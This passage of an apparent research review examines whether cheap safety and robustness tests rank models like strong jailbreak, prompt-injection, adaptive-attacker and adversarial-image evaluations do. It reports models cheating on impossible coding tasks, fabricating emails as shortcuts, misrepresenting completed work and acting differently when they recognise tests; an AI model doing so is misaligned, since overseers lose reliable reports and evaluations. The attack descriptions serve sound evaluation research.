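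Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rankings directly in *EVALBUILDER*. They gave AI agents 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive programming benchmark. The agents could see the reference scores of seven models and test their drafts on those models. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, stayed hidden until the agents submitted their work. Five agents each built one substitute for each of two benchmarks, ten in all.

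The worst case was a substitute that DeepSeek-V4-Pro built for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It ordered 14 of 20 pairs of visible models correctly, but only 3 of 22 pairs that included a hidden model. Five of the ten substitutes, however, did better on pairs with a hidden model than on visible pairs. Pooled together, the ten substitutes ordered 56% of visible pairs and 51% of pairs with a hidden model correctly, compared with about 50% for a random ranking. Because most of the substitutes ranked even the visible models poorly, the experiment is weak evidence about how much agreement a good proxy would lose on new models.

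An evaluator should count pairs of two hidden models separately from pairs of a hidden model and a visible one. A substitute that Claude Opus 4.7 built for SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 15 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model. But it gave all three hidden models the same score, so every correct pair compared a hidden model with a visible one. An evaluator could not have used it to choose among the hidden models.

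### Checkpoints of one model

Developers often need to rank versions of one model that differ only in a training setting or in how long they were trained. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) describes this as a harder test than ranking model families, because such versions differ so little. The paper is mainly about shortening benchmarks for models that process images as well as text, by keeping the questions that best separate a panel of models.

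To test the method on close variants, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on science questions with 8 or 12 different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. They also took eight checkpoints from a single run. They then ranked the variants on 5% of the test questions and compared that ranking with the one from the full test.

The choice of questions mattered more for the variants than for ordinary models. Compared with keeping the questions on which models' results varied most, their method raised the Spearman correlation by an average of 0.082 on the variants, but by only 0.019 on a panel of 30 models from different families. The gain was also inconsistent, ranging from 0.04 to 0.28 in one experiment with 12 learning rates, depending on the random seed used in training. When there are so few variants and they are nearly alike, a few uninformative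 questions can change the ranking.

These averages cover only the eight sets of variants whose ranking on the full test stayed stable when Ok and colleagues resampled the questions. A safety team needs to check its reference evaluation the same way. Suppose strong attacks succeed on 50% of requests for one checkpoint and 52% for another. With 300 independent requests per checkpoint, the reference evaluation will rank the two correctly only about 69% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 3,400 requests per checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints face the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones.

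This is consistent with the high correlations that Beyer and colleagues found during safety training, because their checkpoints probably differed much more in robustness than a few late checkpoints would.

### Orderings that survive

Rankings often hold up surprisingly well, and the best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on images like their training data and on images from a different source. Accuracy was usually lower on the unfamiliar images, but a straight line predicted one accuracy from the other almost perfectly after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variance among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tested on a newly collected version of it. It accounted for 98.4% among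 162 models tested on satellite photographs taken in later years than their training images.

A rising line with so little scatter preserves nearly the whole ranking. The line also held across very different kinds of model. On CIFAR-10, decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern neural networks, and changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data only moved the network along the line.

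Miller and colleagues also list exceptions. The relation broke down when they added certain kinds of random noise to the images. When the task was to find tumours in tissue samples, models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new one. With wildlife photographs, the outcome depended on how they divided the data. Even in the division that gave a clear trend, models first trained on another large image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Two models with equal accuracy on familiar photographs could therefore differ on photographs from new cameras.

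In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for the conditions under which the trend breaks. It weakened for distortions that affect fine detail, such as noise and pixelation. For some of these distortions, one method of pruning networks (removing many of their weights) even made the correlation negative, so models that were more accurate on clean images tended to be less accurate on distorted ones. Some models built from CLIP, a family of networks pretrained on large and diverse data, did better on unfamiliar images than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found no single property that consistently explained which models departed from the trend. Pruning and pretraining are the worrying cases for a safety proxy because both change how developers make models, and safety training changes often.

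Ok and colleagues provide more recent evidence that rank agreement can hold for newer models. They chose questions using the 15 oldest models on their panel, then used those questions to rank the 15 newest. The average Spearman correlation with the ranking from the full set of questions was 0.936, no worse than the 0.925 they got by dividing the models at random. This was only one split, and they had used all 30 models for some earlier steps, such as discarding questions that every model answered correctly. Predicting the full ranking was also easier than it would be for a jailbreak proxy, because the short test was a subset of the full one. The same questions may still be hard for models released next year, but a new defence can change how models' responses to plain requests relate to their responses to disguised ones.

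### From small models to large ones

Beyer and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so their results don't show whether direct prompting would rank much larger models equally well. Wang and colleagues included larger models but studied a different pair of tests. They compared AgentHarm scores with resistance to jailbreaks on 19 models released in 2024 and 2025, including Llama models with 70 billion weights and commercial models such as GPT-4.1. The partial correlation, adjusted for general knowledge, was 0.72. When they resampled the developers, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, which is too wide to tell whether the proxy is poor or excellent.

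The jailbreak test consisted of 50 harmful requests in three published disguises, so it was much weaker than the ensemble. With only one disguise, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the correlation with AgentHarm fell to 0.50.

AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score on graduate-level science questions. Some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. If so, a more capable successor that was equally willing to help would look less safe.

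## When the attack, the harm or the setting changes

A proxy can fail even on the models it was validated on if the evaluation it stands in for changes. Beyer and colleagues tested chat models, comparing direct prompting with an ensemble that tried 727 prompts per request. Real attackers may make ten attempts or ten thousand, want a different kind of help, or target an agent that reads email and runs code.

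### The attack budget

Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt at request i succeeds. If attempts are independent, the share of N requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts is:

ASR(k) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of complying with each request, while model B always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
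|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% |

The order reverses at the sixth attempt. A test with one attempt per request measures only the average of the pᵢ values, which is 1% for A and 5% for B. With k attempts, the result depends roughly on how many requests have a chance of success above 1/k, which is hard to infer from the average.

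An evaluator can tell these two models apart just by sending the same requests twice. Out of 300 requests, B complies with the same 15 both times, while A complies with about three each time, almost never the same three. Most models are between these extremes, so forecasting their risk at a large budget requires estimating how the pᵢ values are spread.

Results from a small number of attempts may not predict how often an attack succeeds over many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, those rates would have been 38% and 99%.

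Now suppose that an evaluator had stopped at ten attempts and tried to forecast the result for 100. At least two simple models fit the first two figures exactly:

- If some attack scenarios never work and the rest all have an equal chance, then 61% of them are vulnerable, with a 7.7% chance per attempt. The forecast for 100 attempts is 61%.
- If the chances vary smoothly across scenarios, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for modelling unknown probabilities), the forecast is 85%.

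The measured 63% is much closer to the first forecast, but the evaluator could not have known before the measurement which forecast to trust. A rival model with a known rate of 70% at 100 attempts would have looked less safe than Opus 4.5 under one forecast and safer under the other.

### Attackers that learn

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a competent attacker learns from each refusal. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the effect of this learning with 21 scenarios they wrote, in which one AI model attacks another, for example by trying to make it reveal a password or accept a forged reviewer score for a research paper. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, but the defender does not remember earlier rounds.

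On three scenarios, attackers that couldn't see what had happened in earlier rounds won none of 36 battles. Attackers with access to that history won 13 of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. An evaluator who sampled independent attempts and put the results into the formula would have badly underestimated the risk.

In the main experiment, three models each attacked and defended, for a total of 945 battles. Each model defended in 315 battles, and the table shows the share it lost.

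| Defender | Lost in the first round | Lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The first round alone would have been a passable proxy for ranking these three models. It puts Gemini last, although based on only three battles. It can't separate Opus from GPT-5.4, but the 15-round test can't reliably separate them either, because the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). The first round is useless for estimating the level of risk. Even the 15-round rates probably understate the risk from a patient attacker, because the share of successful attacks was still rising when the battles ended.

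Jain and colleagues also recorded successful attacks and replayed them against all three models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed set of attacks can therefore favour models other than the ones it was developed on. Any reference evaluation built on a library of known jailbreaks has this weakness, because each jailbreak was found by attacking a particular model.

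A proxy attack can also become unavailable. Prefilling, one of the three proxies that Beyer and colleagues tested, requires the evaluator to write the start of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company no longer lets developers do this with that model, so outside evaluators can't use the proxy on it.

### From plain requests to jailbreaks

Direct prompting had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with strong attacks on small open models. A newer benchmark gives reasons to doubt that this holds for a panel that includes large models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The results cover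 11 techniques, which all use a single message and don't adapt to the model.

The average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under jailbreaks, but the increase was concentrated in the three smallest models, where it averaged about 21 percentage points. This implies an average change of about zero for the five larger models, three of which (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. A small and a large model with the same score on plain requests would typically end up about 20 points apart under attack. Direct prompting could therefore rank models correctly within each size group and still rank a mixed panel poorly.

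Maple and colleagues can't yet say why some models did better under attack. The models may recognise well-known jailbreaks and refuse anything similar, in which case new jailbreaks might still work. Or the models may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misunderstood the replies. The risk of misunderstanding depends on the technique. Role-play jailbreaks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks were among the techniques at 12% to 15%. A model can't comply with a request it can't decode, so some of this apparent safety may be incompetence, as with Llama 3.1 8B on AgentHarm.

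The kinds of harm also changed places. In the table below, rank 1 is the harm with the fewest unsafe replies.

| Harm | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Rank, plain | Rank, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 1 | 3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 2 | 6 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 3 | 1 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 4 | 4 |
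| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 5 | 8 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 6 | 7 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 7.5 | 11 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 7.5 | 2 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 9.5 | 10 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 9.5 | 9 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | 11 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.48. A developer who used plain requests to decide which safeguards to strengthen would have put violent crime last, because only three of 192 replies were unsafe. Under attack, the unsafe rate for violent crime was more than ten times as high. The ranking under attack is uncertain, though, because the rates are all within eight percentage points of one another and each depends on only 24 underlying requests.

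Maple and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and found that the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They consider it stable enough for relative grades, which divide each model's rate of unsafe replies by that of a reference model.

Those error rates can't have applied to the whole benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies and an even larger share of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of all replies, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have flagged a far smaller share of safe replies on the benchmark than in the human-labelled sample, probably because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But if the judge's accuracy depends so strongly on the type of reply, it probably also differs between models that refuse in one line and models that refuse with a long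 explanation.

Dividing by a reference model's rate doesn't remove this kind of error, because false alarms add to the measured rate, whereas division cancels an error that multiplies every rate by the same factor. Suppose the reference model's true rate is 5% and another model's is 20%, four times as high, which would be graded "poor". With the error rates from the labelled sample, the measured rates would be 40% and 47%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the grade rises to "good". The two models stay in the same order, but only because the example gives both the same error rates.

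### Which harm, and who scores it

When two safety benchmarks disagree, the cause may be their requests or their scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two using five benchmarks that all derive their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered every benchmark's requests once, and all five benchmarks' scorers assessed each reply. A scorer here means the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold.

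The share of replies counted as unsafe could vary greatly with the choice of scorer. On requests from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer counted 97% of replies as unsafe. Three others counted about 45%, 35% and 29%, and the strictest counted 12%. A scorer that flags 97% of replies leaves almost no differences to rank, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it from their rankings.

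Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across sets of requests. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, a result the paper calls suggestive because its sample is small. The rankings were unstable mainly in the middle, as in Zhang's experiment with the wording of judge prompts. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models with their refusal behaviour deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. But one model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions depending on the requests and scorer, and a medical model moved across six.

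Khan and Hadfield-Menell then tested whether benchmarks' rankings agree for particular harms, using a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. If "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, their privacy rankings should agree with each other more closely than either one agrees with the same benchmark's rankings for other harms. The table gives average Spearman correlations.

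| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
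| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.96, so these narrow passes and the narrow failures below them mean little. The last three rows are more informative. A privacy proxy taken from one benchmark would poorly predict another benchmark's privacy ranking, even though both are meant to measure privacy. Many of the disputed replies were borderline, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers count such replies as harmful, while others accept them unless they contain usable instructions.

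The high correlations in the right-hand column could come from a general willingness to refuse that protects a model against many harms at once or, more worryingly, from a quirk in how a benchmark is scored. The panel also includes three models without their normal refusals, which makes high agreement more likely.

Among more capable models, changing the harm can reverse the ranking. In the password scenario, Jain and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3. In the scenario with the forged reviewer score, Opus lost none of 60, GPT-5.4 lost 1 and Gemini lost 26. They had picked these two scenarios because a smaller first run showed large gaps, but the gaps persisted in the new battles. An overall ranking of the three models therefore depends on how many scenarios of each type a benchmark includes.

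It also depends on which weaknesses a developer has fixed. Adding a paragraph that told the defenders to trust the original task over later additions cut their losses in the reviewer-score scenario from 13 of 45 battles to none, but in the password scenario they lost 18 of 45 with or without it.

### From chat to agents

Most safety tests send a question to a model on its own, but companies often deploy models inside scaffolds, software that breaks up tasks, calls tools or passes work between several copies of a model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold alternates reasoning with tool use, the multi-agent scaffold adds a round of revision, and the map-reduce scaffold splits a question among several workers and combines their answers. The tests used four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy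 (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusal of harmless requests.

The figures below are percentages of acceptable responses across all benchmarks. Gemini has no sycophancy results, which inflates its figure because sycophancy had by far the lowest scores.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
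| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Spearman correlation with direct | – | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| The same without Gemini | – | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The multi-agent scaffold shows that a ranking can change even when the average barely does. It lowered the average score by only 0.8 points, which Gringras treats as equivalent to no change, yet it reshuffled the models more than map-reduce did. The reshuffling is smaller than the coefficients suggest, though, because the last four models are within two points of one another under this scaffold, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 2,500 responses per model. The change is clearer for Llama 4, which started six points behind GPT-5.2 and ended level with it.

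Some of the apparent change in safety comes from a change in how the question is asked. Many of the benchmark items are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options before passing the question to its workers. In a separate experiment without that scaffold, Gringras gave five models the same sycophancy questions with and without answer options. The models avoided sycophancy 34% of the time with options and 53% without them, though the two formats also needed different scoring methods. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

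Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient, G, which measures how far differences in models' overall scores reflect lasting differences between the models rather than the choice of benchmarks and setups. A G of 1 would mean the overall score is perfectly dependable. The estimate was 0.251, but its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the overall score could be worthless or very good. That uncertainty is a reason not to base a release decision on such a score, but it isn't evidence that models have no general level of safety.

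Developers see similar reversals between versions of one model. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic compares Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 55%. But when the models operated a computer through its graphical interface, Opus 4.6 took unapproved shortcuts, such as making up emails, notably more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic also largely agrees with an assessment that Opus 4.6 learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but hasn't fully carried this over to work with tools. A chat-based proxy would miss that weakness, and would misrank two agents if only one had it.

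### Do agent benchmarks agree with one another?

An evaluator might hope to avoid the problem by using a cheap agent test as the proxy for an expensive one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that this would fail badly. They ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, in which users ask for harmful tasks
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test resistance to prompt injection
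- ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target

They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares several rankings at once and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones.

The first of two reasons to distrust this figure is that InjecAgent hardly ranks the models, since ten of the 12 scored zero. Of the 11 models with results on every benchmark, only Grok 4.20 failed any InjecAgent case, and it failed one of 50.

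The second is that the AgentDojo scores may be inverted. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. The original benchmark paper, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes a security function that checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. If the score is 1 when the attacker succeeds, then one minus the score is the share of attacks that failed. Li and colleagues appear to have used Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, whose documentation doesn't resolve the question because it defines security as avoiding the attacker's goal and, in the same line, calls it the attack success rate.

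The results themselves point to an inversion. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supposedly fell for every one of 250 attacks, while Grok 4.20, the worst model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, was the safest. This is hard to reconcile with other measurements:

- With its standard attack, Inspect Evals records a success rate of 8.5% against the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against GPT-4o.
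- *AutoDojo* (2026) gives 50.4% on AgentDojo for Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defence.
- A single strong attack in Gray Swan's benchmark worked 4.7% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost fewer than 10% of their 15-round battles in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

Li and colleagues explain the perfect failure rates by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They support this by showing that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's environments. But that check can't detect an inverted ranking, because reversing the scores in every environment leaves the correlations between environments unchanged.

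An inverted AgentDojo column would change the conclusion. W is 0.19 when recalculated from the published, rounded scores for the 11 models with complete scores, with a correction for ties. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to 0.56 (p of about 0.01). Much of that agreement comes from Grok, which would then be the worst model on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, and W for the other three benchmarks is 0.48. Three unrelated rankings would give 0.33 on average, and the difference from 0.48 could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

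The inversion is likely but unproven, so the study shouldn't count as evidence that agent benchmarks contradict one another. The corrected figures would be only weak evidence that the benchmarks agree about anything except Grok. Before computing any coefficient, an evaluator should run a model known to be weak through both tests and confirm that it scores badly on each.

### Models that recognise a test

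A model may also behave differently because it notices that someone is testing it. In the system card, Anthropic reports that this awareness moderately affects the behaviour of its recent Opus models, mainly how readily they cooperate with misuse or harmful instructions. Attack success rates measure that cooperation. Anthropic nonetheless doesn't think the effect has hidden important problems in Opus 4.6, citing better tests, tools for inspecting the model's internal processing, and observations from real use.

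These findings concern individual models, and it is not yet known whether recognising tests changes the order of different companies' models. The order would stay the same if recognition lowered every model's measured rate by the same factor, but it can reverse if some models recognise tests more often than others. Suppose model A complies with 10% of harmful requests in real use and model B with 5%, and both refuse whenever they recognise a test. If A recognises 80% of tests and B recognises 20%, their measured rates are 2% and 4%, so A looks safer than B although it is less safe in real use.

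Rank agreement cannot detect this error. If A recognises the proxy and the reference evaluation equally well, both tests will rank it ahead of B, and the coefficient will be high. Detecting the problem requires a comparison with behaviour outside tests, but even with data from real use, the order of two models can depend on how the conversations are sampled. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on real conversations that users had rated or automated filters had flagged, and Opus 4.6 more often misrepresented how much of its work it had completed. When both models instead continued the same problematic conversations from earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 misrepresented this less often than Opus 4.5.

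## Cheap and strong attacks on image-classifier leaderboards

Image-classifier researchers have been comparing cheap and strong attacks for longer than language-model researchers have. A change to a photograph that is too slight for most people to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Developers have published dozens of defences, usually with test results that seemed to show they worked. Other researchers then tested many of these defences with stronger attacks, so we can check how well the original tests ranked them.

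### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

An evaluator first limits how much the attacker may change an image. The best-known test uses the small images of CIFAR-10, and the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit.

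Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. A better attack might succeed where this one failed. A weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is, and it can also change the ranking, because some defences interfere with particular attacks much more than others do.

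Most attacks use the gradient, which describes how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They change the pixels in whichever direction increases the error, recalculate the gradient and repeat. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes little compute and often works well.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses the term *gradient masking* for any defence that works by making the gradient useless, for instance by making it tiny, noisy or misleading. The classifier still mislabels slightly altered images, but attacks that rely on the gradient can no longer find them.

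Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier converts a raw score for each class into a probability. If it is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual error measure, cross-entropy, can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published classifier that labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. A cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the raw scores by a constant changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it made PGD far more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same kind of rounding error in networks trained on voting data.

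### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's combination of attacks, AutoAttack, has four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR works the same way but uses an error measure that stays the same when all the raw scores are multiplied by a constant.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and looks only at the classifier's output, so it doesn't need a gradient.

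AutoAttack counts a classifier as failing on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. Its settings are fixed, which leaves developers less room to test their own defences badly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers from published work. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

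### How 25 defences changed places

The largest group in this experiment consists of 25 defences tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Croce and Hein list each defence's originally reported robust accuracy, its accuracy under each of the four attacks and its accuracy under AutoAttack as a whole. The rank correlations below are our calculations from those figures. Four of the defences show how far the rankings differ:

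| Defence | Reported | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best as reported | 68.7% (1st) | 71.4% (2nd) | 36.5% (17th) |
| Second best as reported | 66.9% (2nd) | 69.6% (3rd) | 26.9% (22nd) |
| Best under AutoAttack | 62.5% (3rd) | 61.7% (5th) | 59.5% (1st) |
| Best under APGD-CE | 31.4% (24th) | 89.5% (1st) | 0.0% (25th) |

The squared rank differences between the reported and AutoAttack accuracies add up to 1,604, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 1,604)/(25 × 624), or about 0.38. Choosing the defence with the best reported accuracy would have led to a selection regret of 23 points. Choosing by APGD-CE would have led to a regret of almost 60 points, because the defence that scored highest against that attack, at 89.48%, fell to 0.00% against AutoAttack.

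Each of the four attacks can also serve as a proxy for the whole ensemble:

| Measurement | Spearman with AutoAttack | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 0.38 | 40 points |
| APGD-CE | 0.17 | 89 points |
| Square Attack | 0.24 | 71 points |
| FAB | 0.80 | 58 points |
| APGD-DLR | 0.998 | 4 points |

FAB ranked 24 of the defences almost perfectly but overestimated the robustness of the other one by 58 points. APGD-DLR gave nearly the same order as the full ensemble. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because every image on which APGD-DLR succeeds also counts as a success for AutoAttack. Still, an attack that needs less compute could have replaced the ensemble on this panel, provided that the evaluator picked the right one. APGD-CE, which differs from APGD-DLR mainly in the error measure, did worst.

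Five of the 25 defences account for 1,177 of the 1,604 in summed squared rank differences in the first calculation. Each lost more than 20 percentage points under AutoAttack but kept a robust accuracy above 25%. Without them, the Spearman correlation between reported accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy rises from 0.38 to 0.94. We chose to exclude them after seeing the results, and they caused most of the disagreement, so the 0.94 is not evidence that reported accuracies were otherwise reliable. But if an evaluator had happened to test only the other 20, reported accuracy would have looked like an excellent proxy, with no warning that it could fail.

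Two other defences lost more than 30 points and ended up with almost no robustness. They barely affected the coefficient, because their reported accuracies already put them near the bottom. One fell from 31.4% to 0.00% and moved down a single place.

Agreement between two weak tests can be even more misleading. If we leave out the defence that APGD-CE rated best, again with hindsight, the reported accuracies and the APGD-CE results have a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each has a correlation of only about 0.3 with AutoAttack. For the five defences that caused most of the disagreement with AutoAttack, APGD-CE came within four points of the reported accuracy, so a researcher who used it to check the developers' claims would have confirmed them.

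High accuracy on unaltered images was one warning sign that could be measured without an attack. The seven defences with the highest accuracy on these images all lost at least 15 points under AutoAttack, and only one of the other 18 lost more than 12. This pattern too was found after the fact, and it didn't last. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the ten most robust models on a later leaderboard averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images. That is about as high as the highest accuracy among the seven defences.

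### RobustBench and stronger attacks

That leaderboard is RobustBench, which ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run the tests themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They also exclude three kinds of classifier that standard attacks can't test reliably:

- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs
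- classifiers that make random choices when labelling an image
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image

These rules remove many of the defences most likely to disrupt a ranking. Agreement with RobustBench is therefore limited evidence for a proxy, which may not have been tested on the kinds of defence where proxies tend to fail.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a classifier that follows the leaderboard's rules. Croce and colleagues found a case in which Square Attack, which can't see the gradient, lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points after the three gradient-based attacks had run. Attacks that use the gradient should normally do better, so this result suggests gradient masking. The developers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack measured 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running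 it once, the figure fell to 7.40%.

AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks, and RobustBench flags the entry as potentially unreliable. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. RobustBench invites researchers to submit better attacks, including *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of a particular defence. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and inherently cannot be standardised, so RobustBench uses them to supplement AutoAttack.

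Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence, shows how large the difference can be. It combines a network's predictions for noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 61.8% with AutoAttack and about 11% with adaptive attacks. Their team included Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack. The figures come from only 100 images, but a drop of about 50 points is far too large to be due to chance. RobustBench's rules would have excluded the defence because it relies on randomness.

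Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't require a stronger attack. They altered the classifier so that every image had a mislabelled neighbour within the limit, then measured how often the original evaluation found one. It found one only 60% of the time, which showed that the evaluation was too weak.

Adaptive attacks can also give wrong results. In an earlier version of the paper, a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The defence's developer found it, and the researchers corrected their results. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

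Language-model defences have had similar problems. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, although the reported attack success rates for most of the 12 had been near zero.

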